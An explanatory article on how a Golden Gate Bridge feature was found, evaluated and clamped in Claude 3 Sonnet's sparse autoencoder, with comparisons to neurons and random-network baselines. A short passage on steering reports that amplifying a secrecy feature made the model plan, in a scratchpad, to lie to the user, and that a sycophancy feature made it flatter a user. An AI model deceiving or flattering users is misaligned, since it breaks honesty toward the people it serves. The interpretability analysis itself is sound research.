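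In a second test, the feature fired on all five passages, but one came from a different strength group. When four passages came from the strongest group and the fifth from the weakest, the model found the odd one out 51% of the time. Passages on which a feature fires weakly therefore often differ recognisably from those on which it fires strongly. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these features cannot be both monosemantic (having one meaning) and binary (representing a concept that is either present or absent). A feature could still have one meaning that comes in degrees, but they found no clear evidence of such features.

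These results make it less likely that weak firings are pure noise, at least in SmolLM2. They don't show that the weak firings fit the feature's name, because the first test used no description. A feature might fire weakly on a recognisable kind of text unrelated to its strongest examples.

Templeton and colleagues do not think very weak firings mean much. They report that setting activations below a threshold to zero can improve specificity without greatly increasing the autoencoder's reconstruction error. They also argue that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour, so they find it encouraging that these are the specific ones. But even if each weak firing has less impact, weak firings could matter together if there are many more of them. One commenter on Aizi's post noted that removing small activations does hurt a model's predictions, although less than removing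 large ones. He also suggested that several features firing weakly at once could represent something like deception, which someone who discarded weak firings would miss.

### Counting the same firings in different ways

How often the bridge feature appears to fire on something else depends heavily on how we count, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the feature fires 2,000 times. Of these firings, 100 (5%) are strong, with an activation of 10, and all of them concern the bridge. The other 1,900 (95%) are weak, with an activation of 1, and only 95 of them (5%) concern the bridge.

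| How each firing counts | Relevant | Total | Share about the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 195 | 2,000 | about 10% |
| In proportion to its strength | 1,095 | 2,900 | about 38% |
| In proportion to the square of its strength | 10,095 | 11,900 | about 85% |
| Only if it is strong | 100 | 100 | 100% |

Counting every firing equally suits someone who wants to know what it means when the feature is active at all. The same commenter suggested weighting firings by strength, since stronger ones add more to the autoencoder's reconstruction. Because the autoencoder's loss measures squared error, squaring a firing's strength roughly estimates how much error dropping it would add. By that measure, the weak firings account for only 16% of the total here, which fits the paper's remark that rounding small values to zero does little harm.

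Counting only strong firings gives a perfect score but discards 95 of the 195 times the feature correctly responded to the bridge. A threshold can therefore make a feature more specific but less sensitive. In the discussion of his post, Aizi suggested that ignoring firings below about 50% of a feature's maximum might help.

The result also depends on numbers that nobody outside Anthropic knows. If $p$ is the share of firings that are strong, $r$ is how many times stronger they are, and $q$ is the share of weak firings that are relevant, the share weighted by strength is

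$$\frac{pr + (1-p)\,q}{pr + (1-p)}$$

With $p = 0.05$, $r = 10$ and $q = 0.05$, this gives the 38% in the table. If 10% of firings are strong instead of 5%, the share rises to 55%. Both values of $p$ are consistent with what Aizi read off the graph, allowing for a small error, but only $p = 0.1$ puts most of the feature's total activation on the bridge.

The share also depends on what counts as "relevant". Suppose 40% of the weak firings score at least 1 because they involve other landmarks or occur in passages that mention San Francisco. Counting all of these as relevant raises the share to about 43% when firings count equally and 61% when they are weighted by strength. The median firing would still score 0, as Aizi observed.

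*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) raises a similar problem for whole dictionaries. It notes that researchers usually average over features as if each were equally important, although a few features supply much of the activation. In the hundreds of dictionaries examined, the ten features that fired most often, out of thousands, typically supplied 7.8% of the activation on each input. The features that contributed most were also systematically less interpretable. Weighting by strength therefore makes a dictionary look worse, although it makes the bridge feature's firings look better.

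### Does the feature miss mentions of the bridge?

Templeton and colleagues did not measure sensitivity properly, both because they lacked unbiased test text and because a feature may represent something narrower than its label. The apostrophe feature that missed words like "don't" is an example, and in such cases the label is at fault. Templeton and colleagues expect this problem to be harder to handle for more abstract features.

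Aizi proposed searching a large collection of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting the feature's activation on each occurrence, which avoids both difficulties. He called this a test of specificity, but by the usual definitions it measures sensitivity. If the feature often failed to activate on the phrase, that would be a serious limitation. The plot would also show how strongly the feature fires on ordinary mentions, and so how many of them a given threshold would discard. But a good result wouldn't distinguish a feature for the bridge from a feature for the phrase itself. The test also leaves out passages that describe the bridge without naming it.

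Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, later measured sensitivity without relying on labels. They collected 15 passages on which a feature fired and had a language model write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires. The language model received no description of the feature. In early trials, adding one made the feature less likely to fire on the new passages, apparently because descriptions were often too general.

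A test of 2,061 features from a dictionary of about a million for Google's model Gemma 2 2B found that most had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. So a feature can have a clear meaning when it fires and still fail to fire on most similar text.

Poorly written passages could have caused these misses, so Tian and colleagues had people compare the passages with the originals without knowing which were which. People rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of passages that had activated it.

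Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with about a million. One cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a general feature doesn't fire because a more specific one fires instead. For example, a feature for mathematics may fail to fire on algebra if algebra has its own feature. Larger dictionaries have more of these specific features, so absorption can occur in more cases. Plain ReLU dictionaries, the type Anthropic used for Sonnet, were among the least sensitive in a comparison of seven designs.

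This trend may not hold for Sonnet's dictionary of 34 million features, which came from a much larger model. The tests also excluded any feature that fired fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens, and they counted even weak activation as a success. A feature could therefore score well even if it fired strongly on only a few of the new passages.

Another approach is to reword a passage and see which features remain active. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, did this with dictionaries that keep only the $k$ highest-scoring features on each input. In their largest dictionary for the small model GPT-2, features that fired on at least half of the inputs survived rewording 96% of the time, compared with 58% for features that fired on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs. Rewording removed features that had barely made the top $k$ 94% of the time, compared with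 0.6% for those furthest above the cutoff. Sonnet's dictionaries don't rank features this way, but rewording would presumably also easily deactivate a feature just above its own firing threshold.

Tian and colleagues found that letting more features fire at once made features more sensitive on average, while Huang and colleagues found that it made the less frequent ones much less sensitive. The two studies used different dictionaries, tests and groups of features, so both could be right. Results also varied between models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, even the less frequent features still fired after rewording more than 90% of the time, while in Gemma 2 9B about a third of them stopped firing.

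Even these less frequent features fire often compared with those in the largest Sonnet dictionary, where the average live feature fires on at most about 1 token in 40,000. The studies therefore provide little evidence about a feature as specialised as one for a single bridge.

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, added adjectives such as "yellow" to sentences such as "This is a shovel" and found that typically 20% to 60% of the features originally active on the noun stopped firing. Features that represent the object should have stayed active, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. Some of the lost features may have represented something that did change, such as the noun coming directly after "a". But the loss is large enough to justify testing the bridge feature in the same way, with phrases such as "the foggy Golden Gate Bridge".

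### From many kinds of input to one meaning

Anthropic cites its features' responses to several languages and to pictures as evidence that the features are abstract. For the bridge feature, these responses do show that it is not tied to one word form.

But responding to many forms of one thing is different from responding to only that thing. Write $B$ for a token that concerns the bridge and $F$ for a token on which the feature fires. The sentences and pictures provide some evidence about the feature's sensitivity, $P(F \mid B)$. Its specificity is $P(B \mid F)$. By Bayes' rule, the two are connected as follows:

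$$P(B \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid B)\,P(B)}{P(F)}$$

Suppose that one token in a million concerns the bridge and that the feature fires on every such token, in every language. If it fires on one token in 100,000 overall, then only 10% of the tokens it fires on concern the bridge ($P(B \mid F) = 0.1$). Testing the feature on bridge text in more languages would not reveal this, because that measures $P(F \mid B)$, which is already 1. A researcher has to look at text that is not about the bridge.

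A feature for famous landmarks, or even one that fires on everything, could also fire on the bridge in all six languages and in a photograph. The bridge feature had the highest average activation on every sentence, which counts against the most general alternatives, but a feature for a small group of related landmarks might also rank first. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reports that features with similar themes were hard to tell apart in Llama 3.1.

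The best evidence against these alternatives comes from Opus's scores. A feature for landmarks in general should also fire strongly on the Eiffel Tower, but the bridge feature's strongest firings were essentially all about the bridge. The Wikipedia sentences also made the feature fire strongly. These results support the claim that a strong firing indicates the Golden Gate Bridge, but not the same claim about weak firings.

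The transit feature is harder to judge. It fires on trains, ferries and wormholes, and weakly on through-holes. A reader could call it one abstract feature for getting through or across something, or a polysemantic feature that mixes transport, physics and engineering.

For this reason, Zhang and Wang define monosemanticity relative to a set of concepts at a stated level of detail. Fixing this level before looking at the examples keeps a researcher from widening the description until it fits them all. They also imagine a feature that fires only on Socrates and Los Angeles, which no reasonable description could treat as one concept. If such a feature is active on 0.01% of tokens, a random sample of text will probably include neither subject, so a researcher could easily miss the second meaning.

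The Golden Gate Bridge feature could be described as representing either the bridge itself or San Francisco's landmarks as a group. Under the broader description, weak firings on Alcatraz would count as correct, but those on similar bridges elsewhere and on unrelated text would still be errors. The broader description would also fit the strong firings less well, because a feature for the whole group should respond strongly to the other landmarks too.

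## Are the features more specific than single neurons?

On ordinary text, the features are more specific than single neurons. Templeton and colleagues compared randomly chosen features with randomly chosen neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the features did better whether people or Claude 3 Opus judged the examples. It is unknown whether features are also better at following one concept across languages and pictures, because the paper doesn't report testing neurons for this. Long before the Sonnet dictionary, researchers had found neurons that respond to the same person in photographs, drawings and writing, first in the human brain and then in an image network. Later experiments with random networks also make it harder to say what a high interpretability score proves.

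### Cells for Jennifer Aniston

In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded from eight people with epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. In each session, the patient looked at roughly 90 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. One cell in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, fired at all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own but barely responded to the other 80 pictures. A cell in another patient fired at photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name.

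The team recorded 993 units, where a unit is either one neuron or several that could not be told apart in the electrode's recording. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded consistently to different pictures of the same person or thing. Even with a small set of pictures, eight of the 51 were not specific to one subject and responded this way to two different individuals, or to an individual and an object.

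Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that any cell represents only Aniston, partly because they found pictures that units responded to so quickly. Suppose a patient knows 10,000 people, places and things, and each unit responds to exactly one of them. The 94 or so pictures in a first session would then include the right one for about 0.9% of units, or 9 out of 993. In fact, 132 units responded. The team had chosen some pictures after interviewing the patient, which would raise the expected number, but probably not fifteenfold. Many of these units therefore probably respond to other things that the patients never saw during the recordings.

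Later reports fit this. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes a cell that fired at pictures of Oprah Winfrey and at her written and spoken name, and less strongly at the actress Whoopi Goldberg. The Golden Gate Bridge feature similarly fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks.

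### Spider-Man in an image network

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found similar neurons in the image-processing part of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. One neuron responds to photographs of Spider-Man, comics and drawings of him, and images of the word "spider". Chris Olah and Shan Carter worked on both this study and the later Sonnet dictionary.

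The team looked most closely at a neuron for Donald Trump, the only person for whom they found a neuron in every CLIP model. They hand-labelled about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. Of the images with activations more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% were related to Trump. The neuron also responded, more weakly, to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. So an ordinary neuron, like the bridge feature, can be very specific at high activations and broader at lower ones.

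CLIP has no dedicated neuron for most of the people it recognises. It represents them with combinations of neurons. For example, the Trump neuron contributes to the representation of Pence.

Goh and colleagues also checked a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer. They classed 76% as interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%), 18% as polysemantic and 6% as uninterpretable. The 76% may be too high, because the team judged neurons partly by the images that activated them most, and such images make polysemantic neurons look more interpretable than they are. An interpretable neuron also didn't have to represent a single narrow concept. The researchers thought of these neurons as something like topics, which is why one neuron can cover both Spider-Man and spiders.

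In 2023, Schwettmann and colleagues reported that transformers trained only on text contain neurons that respond to images. Neurons were therefore already known to respond to a concept in several forms when the Sonnet study appeared, so this ability alone does not distinguish features from neurons. A dictionary is worth training only if its features respond to fewer unrelated concepts than the model's neurons do.

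### Random features and random neurons in Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues first had to rule out that the dictionary's features were just copies of Sonnet's neurons. The residual stream contains the output of every earlier layer of neurons, so a feature learned from it could match a single neuron in one of those layers. In that case, a researcher could read the neuron directly, without a sparse autoencoder.

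The researchers used the Pearson correlation to compare a random subset of features from the 1M dictionary with every neuron in all the preceding layers. This correlation is 1 when two activations rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 when they have no linear relation. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. The researchers also examined the best-matching neurons for a random set of features and found almost no resemblance in meaning between the two. They found no strong correlation between features and single coordinates of the residual stream either.

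This shows that most features are not copies of neurons, but the neurons could still be just as easy to interpret. The team made three further comparisons:

| Method | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading examples by hand | 50 features and 50 neurons | Neurons appeared significantly less interpretable and typically fired in several unrelated contexts |
| Automated interpretability: Opus explains a unit, then predicts its activation on new examples | 100 features and 100 neurons | Features were significantly more interpretable on average |
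| Scoring firings from 0 to 3 for relevance, as for the bridge feature | Random features, and neurons from the layer just before | Features were significantly more specific |

The samples were random, so they provide some of the best evidence in the paper about features in general. The bridge feature could be an exceptional success, but an average over random features cannot depend on a few successes chosen for display. However, the text of the paper doesn't give the size of either scored difference, and features could be "significantly more specific on average" even if many were less specific than many neurons.

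The comparison also favours the features because they are computed from the combined output of all earlier layers, while the neurons in the specificity test come from a single layer and may each capture only part of a concept. The 2023 one-layer study avoided this problem because its dictionary was trained on the same neurons it was compared with, and it found a large gap between features and neurons.

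Features and neurons also fire at different rates, which complicates the comparison. In the 1M dictionary, fewer than 300 of about a million live features are active on a token, so the average feature fires on fewer than one token in 3,400. If a neuron is active on one token in ten, we would have to ignore all but the strongest 0.3% of its activations to make it as rare as the average feature. Many neurons would look far more specific with that cutoff, as the Trump neuron does above 30 standard deviations.

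I would not read too much into such an improvement, because it comes from discarding 99.7% of what the neuron does.

The rest of the neuron's activity still affects the model, so an explanation of what the neuron does has to cover it too.

### Is a correlation of 0.3 small?

In *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, Robert Aizi objected that a correlation of 0.3 is very high. He simulated the search with random data, using about 100,000 tokens and 240,000 neurons, and the best correlation stayed below 0.02. He concluded that the features are far more correlated with neurons than they would be by chance, even if the correlations are not strong in absolute terms.

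A standard approximation supports his figure. If $M$ neurons are independent of a feature and we measure $n$ tokens, the largest correlation will be around

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln M}{n}}$$

With Aizi's numbers, this is about 0.016. His neuron count seems too low by a factor of ten, since the dimensions he assumes (12,000 × 48 × 4) multiply to 2.3 million, but correcting it only raises the result to 0.017.

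Independent noise is a poor baseline, however, because features and neurons both respond to the same text. Imagine a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that fires on 300 tokens in a million, and a neuron for San Francisco that fires on 3,300, including all 300 of the feature's. If both are simply on or off, and both are rare, their correlation is roughly the number of shared firings divided by the geometric mean of the two totals:

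$$\frac{300}{\sqrt{300 \times 3300}} \approx 0.30$$

In this example, the feature and the neuron correlate because the bridge is in San Francisco, so the feature need not be built from the neuron. Aizi had asked for a simple process that yields a correlation of 0.3 without giving individual neurons a large weight, and a shared topic is one such process.

The example also shows that a correlation of 0.3 is a weak match. Only 300 of the neuron's 3,300 firings, or 9%, coincide with the feature's, so someone who used the neuron as a stand-in for the feature would usually be wrong when the neuron fired. More generally, a correlation of 0.3 means that one unit accounts for $0.3^2$, or 9%, of the variance in the other.

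Aizi is therefore right about chance, and Templeton and colleagues are right that most features have no close equivalent among the neurons. The paper reports no comparison with random directions in the residual stream, which would be a more useful baseline. The stream contains the neurons' outputs, so a random direction should also correlate with some neurons, and the comparison would show whether features are unusually close to neurons.

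One of Aizi's co-authors on other work, commenting on his post, agreed that a correlation of 0.3 is high but still took the result as evidence that features are a better unit than neurons. He was more puzzled by the other 18% of features. If the sample is representative, about 185,000 live features in the 1M dictionary have a correlation above 0.3 with some neuron. Some of these features may correspond to neurons that already had a single meaning, and a good dictionary should find those. The paper doesn't report how high the correlations go.

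### The neurons that nobody showed a picture

These comparisons all leave out the examples that made the Sonnet features famous. Templeton and colleagues do not report how any neuron responded to the six Wikipedia sentences about the bridge or to the photographs. Their evidence that features work across languages and images comes from tests that did not include neurons, separate from the tests they used to compare the specificity of features and neurons.

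This omission matters given the CLIP results, because it leaves open which of two useful things the dictionary does. If some of Sonnet's neurons also fire on the bridge in Greek and in a photograph, the dictionary's contribution is to separate the bridge from whatever else those neurons respond to. If no neuron does, the dictionary has recovered something that exists only across many neurons.

Anthropic could run the test fairly easily. The team could take the neurons that correlate best with the bridge feature, record their activations on the same sentences and pictures, and add material about other bridges to measure specificity. A single comparison would be weak evidence, so the team would have to repeat the procedure for a random sample of features for places and people, each with its best-matching neurons.

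### Features from a network that has learned nothing

The automated comparison raises another problem, which is whether a high score means that a feature reflects something the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

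| Version | Model's weights | Vectors for tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Randomised, original token vectors | Random | Learned |
| Fully randomised | Random | Random, but fixed for each token |
| Before training | Initial random values | Initial random values |
| Control | Learned | New random vector each time a token appears |

The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge whether the feature fired on marked tokens in new passages. The scores for the trained and randomised models were much closer to each other than to those for the control. Measures of how well the autoencoders rebuilt the activity were also broadly similar.

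For example, a feature from layer 4 of an untrained model fires on the word "papers". Its strongest examples include abrasive papers, papers that need proofreading and the papers a traveller carries for a vehicle. The description "the word 'papers'" would predict nearly perfectly when the feature fires, even though the feature responds to three unrelated senses of the word and has nothing to do with meaning.

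Random weights can preserve such features. Suppose the activity entering a layer is $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ lists a few active items and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\mathbf{z}$. The directions change, but the same few items are active, so an autoencoder can still find them. In the control, a token starts with no consistent vector, so this structure disappears. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy networks that random layers may make activity sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

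In an online discussion of the result, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter made the same point about single-token features, which are the easiest for a language model to describe and predict. The commenter recalled that Anthropic's 2023 control with scrambled weights had produced many of them. Another commenter blamed the evaluation method and bet that features from random networks would be much worse than those from real models.

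Heap and colleagues have evidence for this reply themselves. They measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$. A feature that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if features became more abstract, but stayed lower in the randomised models. Only the trained model had features that fired on a wide variety of tokens and still matched their descriptions well. According to the revised paper, the findings do not imply that autoencoders fail to learn meaningful features from real models.

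The bridge feature's strong response to the bridge's name in several languages shows that it depends on something Sonnet learned. The Greek, Korean and Russian names share almost no tokens with the English one, so a random network would not be expected to give them similar activity. A high score alone does not show this for an arbitrary feature. The 100 features in Anthropic's comparison may include many that respond to single tokens, and an entropy measurement would show how many.

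### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact, mainly Google's Gemma 2 2B, and randomised part of the dictionary instead. In one version, each decoder vector started in a random direction and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with that direction. The features in this version scored 0.88 for automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary dictionary. Guessing would score 0.5.

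A cosine of 0.8 still allows a vector to turn by 37° from its starting direction. The turned vector can have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to the starting one. That leaves a lot of room to learn in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The encoder vectors, which determine when a feature fires, could also change.

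A stricter version fixed the encoder vectors at random values and trained only the firing thresholds and the decoder. About 30% of its features scored above 0.7, far fewer than in the ordinary dictionary but still a surprising number of describable features for untrained encoder directions.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested how well the single best feature could identify a property of a text, such as its sentiment or language. Dictionaries with random parts scored 0.69, and fully trained ones 0.72. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match almost any property by chance. The same caution applies to any search through millions of features or neurons for the one that best fits a concept.

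In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues used artificial data built from 3,200 known features, whose frequencies varied widely, as they do in real text. Three of the four autoencoder designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. None was the plain design that Anthropic used, but the fact that the Sonnet dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance doesn't establish on its own that they found the features Sonnet uses. Korznikov and colleagues present all this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method.

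## How was the feature turned up, and what did the model do?

Templeton and colleagues turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature by fixing its activation at ten times the highest value they had recorded, then letting the rest of Claude 3 Sonnet run as usual. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. Two days after the paper appeared, Anthropic made a version of Sonnet with the feature turned up available online for 24 hours. The results are good evidence that the feature's direction is related to the bridge, but they concern its decoder vector, whereas the sentences in six languages and the pictures tested its encoder vector.

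### Changing one feature and keeping the rest

To find out what a feature does, Templeton and colleagues change its value while the model runs. They make the change halfway through the model, at the point where they trained the dictionary, in five steps:

1. Run the first half of the model to get the activity $\mathbf{x}$ at a token.
2. Run the sparse autoencoder on $\mathbf{x}$ to get the rebuilt activity $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, and keep the error, $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$, which is the part the dictionary misses.
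3. Set the chosen feature to a fixed value, leave all other features as they are, and compute the rebuilt activity again.
4. Add the error from step 2 to the result.
5. Run the remaining layers on this new activity.

They do this at every token, so the change affects the user's question as well as the model's answer.

Step 4 matters because the dictionary may leave up to 35% of the variance in Sonnet's activity unexplained. If the later layers received only the rebuilt activity, the model's output might change even if nobody had changed a feature.

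The five steps reduce to a short formula. Let $f$ be the feature's current activation, $c$ the value at which the researchers clamp it, and $\mathbf{d}$ its decoder vector, scaled to length 1. The feature normally contributes $f\mathbf{d}$ to the rebuilt activity, and after clamping it contributes $c\,\mathbf{d}$. The rebuilt activity therefore changes by $(c - f)\,\mathbf{d}$, and adding the error gives

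$$\mathbf{x}' = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + (c - f)\,\mathbf{d} + (\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}) = \mathbf{x} + (c - f)\,\mathbf{d}$$

Clamping a feature changes only that feature's contribution to the layer's activity, because the other features and the error stay the same. Clamping it at the value it already has leaves the activity exactly as it was, so any change in the output must come from changing the feature's value.

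Suppose a feature's highest recorded activation is 8. The formula then gives these results:

| Current activation | Clamped to | Added to the activity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 (ten times the maximum) | $80\,\mathbf{d}$ |
| 8 | 80 (ten times the maximum) | $72\,\mathbf{d}$ |
| 3 | 0 | $-3\,\mathbf{d}$ |
| 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| 0 | −16 (minus two times the maximum) | $-16\,\mathbf{d}$ |

The first row is typical of these experiments, because the prompts had nothing to do with the feature's concept. The fourth shows why the researchers sometimes used negative values. Setting an inactive feature to zero has no effect, but setting it to a negative value pushes the activity away from the feature's direction. The ReLU prevents a feature from becoming negative by itself.

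### Why ten times the maximum?

Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp features to values outside the range they had observed in the dictionary's training data to get interesting results. They suspect this is because they changed only one feature at a time, while in ordinary text several related features tend to be active together.

For instance, the five strongest features on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" were all related to the bridge. Suppose each has an activation of 8, and the decoder vectors of the other four each overlap with $\mathbf{d}$ by 0.5. Together they move the activity along $\mathbf{d}$ by $8 + 4 \times 0.5 \times 8 = 24$. The bridge feature alone would need an activation of three times its maximum to move it that far.

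When a feature was set to around 100 times its maximum, in either direction, the model typically produced nonsense, such as the same token repeated indefinitely. The strength needed varied between features, and the team mostly tried values between −10 and 10 times the maximum.

The reason may be the size of the change relative to the model's own activity. The researchers scaled Sonnet's activity so that its squared length averages $D$, the number of dimensions. If $D$ were 4,096, for example, a typical activity vector would have a length of 64, so a change of $80\,\mathbf{d}$ would be longer than the vector it is added to. Transformers usually rescale the stream to a standard length before each layer processes it. If $\mathbf{d}$ is at right angles to the original activity, the original would reach the next layer at about 62% of its normal strength, or 8% with the feature at 100 times its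 maximum. At that strength, the later layers would receive almost the same vector at every token and very little of the prompt, so the model might well keep repeating itself.

### "I am the Golden Gate Bridge"

Anthropic gives the best-known example in its announcement of the paper. When asked "what is your physical form?", Sonnet normally answered that it was an AI model and had none. With the bridge feature amplified, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and said the bridge was its physical form.

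This effect is more specific than making the word "bridge" more likely. The answer is grammatical and fits the question, but it puts the bridge where a description of the model should be. The later layers seem to have combined the added direction with the question's subject. The clamp would push an answer on almost any subject towards the bridge, so this answer doesn't show that Sonnet had come to believe anything about itself.

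The transit infrastructure feature (1M/3) needed less amplification. At five times its maximum activation, it made the model mention a bridge when it otherwise would not have. This fits the label, since the feature fires on bridges. But it also fires on trains, ferries and tunnels, and a feature for bridges alone could have had the same effect. A test of the whole label would check whether the model also mentions tunnels and ferries in answers where a bridge would make less sense.

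Other features changed the model's behavior. Sonnet described itself as a person when the team clamped a feature that responds to dialogue and the notion of an assistant (1M/80091) to minus two times its maximum and asked who it was. With a feature for secrecy (1M/268551) at five times its maximum, the model planned to lie to the user while reasoning in a scratchpad, a space for working through a problem before answering. When a user claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses", Sonnet normally corrected the mistake, but with a feature for sycophantic praise turned up, it flattered the user.

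These are individual examples, as are the tests of the code error feature. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), a later study of steering and social bias, describes the May experiments as qualitative.

### Two vectors, two kinds of evidence

In the formula for clamping, the encoder vector affects the result only through $f$, the feature's current activation. If the feature is inactive, $f$ is zero and the encoder vector has no effect. Even if the feature is at its maximum, clamping it to ten times that value adds 90% as much as it would for an inactive feature.

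If the researchers replaced the bridge feature's encoder vector with one that fires on recipes, the feature would no longer respond to the Greek sentence or the photograph. But if they clamped it at the same value as before, on a prompt that activates neither version, the model would still describe itself as the bridge. If they instead replaced only the decoder vector with one for recipes, the feature would fire on all the same sentences and pictures, but turning it up would presumably make the model write about food.

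Training links a feature's encoder and decoder vectors, because the decoder vector has to help rebuild the activity whenever the encoder makes the feature fire. The two vectors can still point in different directions. In the four-feature example at the start, the encoder and decoder vectors of feature 1 are 37° apart. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which uses the same clamping method, explains that an encoder vector has to distinguish a feature's signal from everything else in the activity, so it may reflect more than that signal. The decoder vector is therefore the more natural choice for representing the feature.

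This separation also makes the steering result more informative. Templeton and colleagues chose the label "Golden Gate Bridge" from passages that activate the feature, then changed the feature on prompts where it was inactive. If the label had been badly wrong, there would have been little reason to expect the model to start talking about the bridge. They call such results compelling evidence that their interpretations match how the model uses the features.

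Anthropic concludes in its announcement that features "causally shape the model's behavior". The experiment shows this for the bridge feature when it is set to ten times its maximum activation. It doesn't show that the feature had any influence when Sonnet read the Greek sentence, or that it affects what Sonnet writes about a photograph.

Setting the feature to zero on those inputs would test both the encoder and decoder vectors, because it removes $f\mathbf{d}$. The encoder determines how much to remove, and the decoder determines the direction. If Sonnet then became worse at naming the bridge in a photograph, but not at naming other landmarks, the feature would have to be both active on the picture and involved in the answer. The experiment with the Kobe Bryant question also set features to zero, but only on English text.

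A 2026 note on the Transformer Circuits Thread shows why evidence about a feature's encoder doesn't establish what its decoder does. Two features can fire on the same prompt but connect to entirely different features later in the model, so that only one of them affects the output. The researchers ranked these later features by connection strength, adjusted for how often each was active together with the earlier feature. With that information, a language model became modestly better at predicting which of several features would have a steering effect on a given prompt.

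*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) criticises the usual way of checking labels, which is to name a feature after the passages that activate it most strongly and then steer it alone at one typical strength. The paper compares this with steering several features together or steering along a random direction, each at a range of strengths. In the small models Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it, these comparisons led to different labels for some features. The original label could describe when a feature is active without describing what it does. The published bridge example steers one feature at one strength, so it is an incomplete check by the paper's standard.

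### Twenty-four hours online

Anthropic released the public version on 23 May 2024. Users could click a bridge logo on its website and talk to a version of Sonnet that brought up the bridge in reply to most questions. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) gives examples. When a user asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It also wrote a love story about a car that couldn't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day.

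Simon Willison (2024), a software developer, tried the model and posted the results on his blog, also under the title *Golden Gate Claude*. He asked for names for a pet pelican, and the first suggestion was "Golden Gate", with the explanation that it suited the bird's "striking orange color and beautiful suspension cables". He also asked for a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels. The ingredients included a box of Golden Gate Bridge bricks and a gallon of seawater, and the instructions included waiting for the fog to roll in and crossing the bridge by helicopter or hot air balloon.

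Even so, the recipe has quantities, seven numbered steps and an instruction to melt the chocolate. The clamp spoiled the recipe's content but left much of its form intact, so the output was more coherent than the nonsense the researchers saw at extreme values. A notice on the page warned users not to expect "reasonable" responses.

Zvi Mowshowitz collected other reactions in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*. One user thought a model this enthusiastic about a subject could be an incredible way to learn about it. Another replied that the setting broke the model too much, because it misread questions and changed the subject, and wished for a slider to adjust the clamped value. If the public version used the paper's procedure, we should expect misreadings, because the clamp adds the bridge direction to every token of the question as well as the answer.

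When Anthropic announced the public version, it said that it had turned the feature up but not by how much. The figure of ten times the maximum comes from the experiment in the paper. Because the public setting is unknown, the demonstration can't show how the effect depends on strength, and nobody outside Anthropic can reproduce it exactly.

### How it differs from a prompt or finetuning

Anthropic called clamping "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activity and stressed that it had not asked the model to pretend. Clamping adds no text for Sonnet to read, as a system prompt (instructions placed before a conversation) would. It also requires no further training on examples, which is how finetuning changes the model itself.

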